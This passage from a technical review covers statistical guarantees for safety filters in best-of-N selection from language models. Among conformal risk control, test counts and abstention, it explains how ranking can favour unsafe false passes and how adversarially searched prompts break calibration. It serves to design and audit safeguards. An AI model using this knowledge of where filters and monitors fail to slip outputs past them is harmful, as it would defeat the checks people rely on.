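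The researchers found these errors only because they graded the programs with a much larger set of tests. If they had graded the programs with the same tests used to select them, every accepted program would have counted as correct.

### Hard checks combined with softer scores

Ramesh and Huang (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Test-Time Scoring for LLM and VLM Candidate Selection*, combine tool-based checks with learned judgments. Their system works as follows:

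1. A configuring model reads the task and chooses which soft scores to use and how much weight to give each.
2. The generator produces 8 or 12 candidates.
3. Three hard checks remove any candidate that fails one of them.
4. The system returns the remaining candidate with the highest combined soft score, or abstains if none remains.

The soft scores include test results, safety margins and ratings by other language models. The system converts each to a value between 0 and 1 and adds up their weighted logarithms:

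$$S(a)=\sum_v w_v\log p_v(a)+\sum_k \lambda_k\log c_k(a)$$

Here $p_v$ measures ordinary qualities and $c_k$ measures safety. The paper prints a minus sign before the second sum, which would reward unsafe candidates, but its text describes the term as a penalty.

The next table shows how much the main score changed from using the generator's first sample. For secure code and question answering, that score combines correctness and safety.

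| Task | Hard checks | Test cases | Change across generators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure code | Program parses, imports and runs once | 25 | +0.01 to +0.12 |
| Robot plans | Valid format, real objects, reachable positions | 15 | −0.07 to +0.07 |
| Competition programming | Program parses, imports and runs once | 150 | +0.18 to +0.21 |
| Answers from documents | Well-formed answer, real citations, right type of answer | 50 | −0.02 to +0.21 |

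Safety alone rose most for code written by Qwen3-Coder, from 0.66 to 0.94. For question answering with gpt-oss-20B, the combined score rose from 0.58 to 0.79. Most of that gain came from correctness, which rose from 0.64 to 0.84, while safety rose from 0.88 to 0.93. Gains were generally largest where the first sample was weakest.

Both headline results need qualifying. The system returned no program for 16% of Qwen3-Coder's tasks, and the scoring counted these abstentions as safe, so they could account for up to 0.16 of the 0.28. The selector also had information a deployed system wouldn't have. For secure code, its soft scores included results from the same test suites that determined the final grades. For question answering, two soft scores used the benchmark's own answers or its list of supporting documents.

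The hard checks also didn't enforce the safety conditions. None of them tested for security flaws, collisions or unsupported claims. These problems affected only the soft scores, so a candidate could make up for them with good scores elsewhere. For two of the 15 robot scenes, the main generator produced no safe plan, and the system released an unsafe one. A hard collision check would have made the system abstain.

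Choosing weights separately for each task did not measurably improve on equal weights. Ramesh and Huang explain that the candidates left after the hard checks had such similar soft scores that changing the weights rarely changed the winner. In competition programming, ranking by test results alone beat the full combination for both generators, 0.68 to 0.66 and 0.60 to 0.59. Some tasks had as few as 15 cases, so small benefits from weighting could have gone unnoticed, but the paper's advice to put effort into reliable hard checks seems right.

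### How many clean tests a claim needs

No finite number of tests can show that a system never breaks a rule, but tests can limit how often it is likely to do so. If the true violation rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no violations in $n$ independent tests is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives a 95% upper limit of about

$$p\le\frac{3}{n}$$

The bank would therefore need about 30,000 tests with no disclosures to claim that fewer than one reply in 10,000 discloses an account number. If any of those tests did disclose one, the bank would need to run more.

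| Violations found | 95% upper limit | Tests needed for a limit of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | about 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | about 47,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | about 63,000 |
| 5 | 10.5/n | about 105,000 |

The bank has to choose $n$ before testing starts, because adding tests after each disclosure until the limit looks acceptable would weaken the claim. If it repairs the system after a failure, it needs fresh tests.

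The tests must also cover enough different prompts. Running 30 prompts 1,000 times each produces 30,000 results but gives little evidence about other prompts. If 5% of prompts reliably caused a disclosure, a random set of 30 would include none of them 21% of the time.

Grading errors weaken the result too. If reviewers miss a fifth of the disclosures, 30,000 apparently clean tests support an upper limit on the disclosure rate of only 1 in 8,000. With 256 candidates per prompt, the bank would have to generate 7.7 million candidates, although people would grade only the 30,000 winners.

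The bank's ban allows no disclosures at all, so a statistical limit can supplement an exact check but can't replace it.

### Choosing a cutoff with a statistical guarantee

The same kind of calculation can set a safety filter's cutoff. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, give a method that limits the average of a chosen loss. For the bank, the loss is 1 if the system sends a reply that discloses an account number and 0 otherwise, including when it abstains. The bank would proceed as follows:

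1. Collect $n$ calibration prompts from the same source as future prompts.
2. For each possible cutoff, count the prompts on which the system would send a disclosure.
3. Choose the most lenient cutoff $\lambda$ for which it and every stricter cutoff satisfy

$$\frac{\text{violations}(\lambda)+1}{n+1}\le\alpha$$

Here $\alpha$ is the highest acceptable violation rate. With 10,000 prompts and $\alpha = 0.1\%$, the chosen cutoff can have at most nine violations.

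The method needs no assumptions about how the filter works, but the calibration prompts and future prompts must be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent draws from the same source meet this condition.

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets as well as future prompts. An operator has only one calibration set, which may by chance make the system look safer than it is. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) uses a Beta distribution to describe how the true violation rate varies between calibration sets. Suppose the bank sets a cutoff just strict enough to eliminate every violation in 9,999 calibration runs. The average violation rate is then guaranteed to be at most 1 in 10,000, but with continuous scores the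 true rate can exceed that for 37% of calibration sets.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, offer a guarantee with a stated confidence level. The version best suited to a safety cutoff has four steps:

1. List the possible cutoffs from strictest to most lenient before looking at the calibration data.
2. For the first cutoff, assume that the true violation rate is above $\alpha$, and calculate how likely so few violations would then be.
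3. If that probability is at most $\delta$, accept the cutoff and test the next one in the same way.
4. Stop at the first cutoff that fails and use the last one that passed.

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the chosen cutoff keeps the violation rate at or below $\alpha$. If even the strictest cutoff fails, the method certifies no cutoff. With 10,000 prompts, a limit of 0.1% and 95% confidence, a cutoff passes if it produces at most four violations, whereas the average guarantee allows up to nine.

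Another advantage of Learn then Test is that it doesn't assume, as conformal risk control does, that a stricter cutoff never increases the loss. In systems that filter and then rank, a stricter cutoff can increase it. Suppose a safe reply has a reward of 0.9 and a safety score of 0.60, while a false pass has a reward of 0.8 and a safety score of 0.70. With a cutoff of 0.50, the system sends the safe reply. Raising the cutoff to 0.65 removes that reply, so the system sends the false pass.

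Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that their method can fail by any amount when the loss can rise this way. They fix this by counting a violation at a given cutoff if the system would commit one at that cutoff or any stricter one. In the example, both 0.50 and 0.65 would then count as violations. This restores the guarantee but may force the bank to use a much stricter cutoff. Learn then Test works even when the loss doesn't fall steadily, and *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends conformal risk control to such cases.

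### Calibrating on the selected outputs

*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) describes how to calibrate a filter that judges one action at a time. The operator collects unsafe actions, ranks them by predicted danger and places the cutoff near the low end. With 999 unsafe actions and a target of 1%, the filter refuses any action that scores above the tenth-lowest. A new unsafe action then has at most a 1% chance of passing. A common mistake would be to calibrate the filter on random candidates and then use it with best-of-N.

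That limit applies to one unsafe action drawn at random. If a pool contains 20 unsafe candidates and each has an independent 1% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 18%. The ranking may then favour it, as it did in Wachi and colleagues' simulation.

Few random candidates also score as high as the winners. When each winner is picked from 256 candidates, half of the winners come from the top 0.27% of scores, so a calibration set of 1,000 random candidates would contain about three from that range.

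The bank should therefore run the complete system on each calibration prompt, with the same generator, reward model, filter and N that it will use later. It then has to grade the reply the system would send at each cutoff. It usually needs to grade only a few replies per prompt, since many cutoffs produce the same reply.

*Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (2026) studies systems that pass difficult questions from one model to another. It points out that checking the risk of each stage separately isn't enough to establish the risk of the whole procedure.

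A result at one N doesn't carry over to another either. Gui and colleagues point out that mixing easy and hard prompts can make average quality rise and fall more than once as scores increase. Good results with 16 and 256 candidates therefore don't guarantee good results with 64. If the operator varies N with the available computing power, the calibration runs should vary it in the same way.

Random samples can still be useful if the calculation accounts for how the system selects outputs. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) uses samples from the original generator to calibrate a system that filters outputs. It estimates the error rate among outputs that pass a given cutoff, rather than among all samples. The finite-sample guarantee covers a system that draws from the collected samples. As the number of samples grows, it approaches a guarantee for the full range of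 possible outputs. An operator of best-of-N could similarly reweight graded samples by their chance of being selected.

Some conformal guarantees for language models cover only whether a set of answers contains an acceptable one. *SAFER* (2025) calibrates how many answers to sample, then filters them, and limits the chance that the remaining set contains no acceptable answer. If sampling and filtering each have a 5% error limit, the combined limit is 9.75%. A set with one acceptable answer and nine harmful ones would satisfy this guarantee, which therefore doesn't protect a system that releases the highest-reward answer.

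### When the prompts or the generator change

All these guarantees depend on future cases resembling the calibration data. If no kind of prompt becomes more than ten times as common, the violation rate can increase at most tenfold, provided the rest of the system stays the same. No such limit applies to prompts that were absent from the original source. Someone who searches for prompts that cause disclosures also breaks the assumption, because their prompts are not a random sample.

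A new generator requires recalibration even if the prompts and filter stay the same. It may write disclosures in forms the filter handles worse, or produce safe replies that the reward model ranks lower. A new reward model also requires recalibration, because it can choose different winners from the same candidates.

In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, Kotte (2026) tested whether error rates stay within a target when the data change. The models answered questions, classified text or extracted information, and the system withheld outputs whose reliability scores fell below a cutoff. Kotte calibrated the cutoff on one dataset and applied it to another where the base error rate was above the target. The error rate among accepted outputs exceeded the target in 14 of 16 such transfers.

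Adjusting the cutoff as new results came in helped when the data changed gradually, but it missed the target in the same 14 transfers at every adjustment speed tested. A stricter monitor, which was given the correct answer for every case, certified none of the 16 transfers. For a hard safety constraint, refusing to certify is better than continuing with a cutoff that no longer works, but the bank would need prompt and reliable grading to use such a monitor.

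### Abstentions, fallbacks and human review

A system that always abstains can meet any limit on violations, so a low violation rate means little without the abstention rate. Both rates also need a clear denominator. If 0.1% of all requests lead to a disclosure and the system abstains on 90% of requests, 1% of the replies it sends contain a disclosure. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) describes methods that directly control the error rate among accepted answers.

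Kotte calculates the minimum cost of reducing errors through abstention alone. Suppose a fraction $\mu$ of outputs is wrong and the operator wants at most a fraction $\alpha$ of the released ones to be wrong. Even if every withheld output was wrong, the system must abstain on at least

$$\frac{\mu-\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

of requests. With an error rate of 24% and a target of 10%, the minimum is 15.6%. An imperfect score also withholds some correct outputs, so the actual cost is usually higher.

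In Wachi and colleagues' experiment, 13.4% of the answers selected with the Beaver reward model from 256 candidates were unsafe. To reduce that share to 1% by withholding answers, the system would have to withhold at least 12.5% of them. If some of the other candidates are safe and a better check can identify them, the system can sometimes release one of those instead of withholding an answer.

Feedback from the checks can also reduce abstentions. When Ramesh and Huang told Qwen3-Coder which checks its programs had failed and let it revise them once, abstentions fell from 16% to 4%, and the combined score rose from 0.75 to 0.85. The safety score fell slightly, from 0.94 to 0.92, because abstentions count as safe. The one remaining abstention was a false alarm, because the test environment blocked a file operation that a correct program needed.

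The fallback can be another model or a person instead of a fixed message. *Conformal Arbitrage* (2025) calibrates when to switch from a primary model to a more cautious guardian model. The paper also describes KnowNo, an earlier system that asks a person for help when a robot's planner is too uncertain. Rho and Lee suggest passing a customer's question to a human agent when no candidate is good enough. A guardian model can also make mistakes, so the operator has to include its replies in the calibration.

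The effect of human review depends on which replies people check. If staff see only the replies that the filter rejected, they can release the good ones, so the system withholds fewer of them, but they will never see a false pass. Checking a random 5% of accepted replies before they are sent helps to estimate the violation rate but prevents at most about 5% of violations. To catch most false passes, people would have to check nearly every selected reply. At 30 seconds each, a million replies would take more than 8,000 hours.
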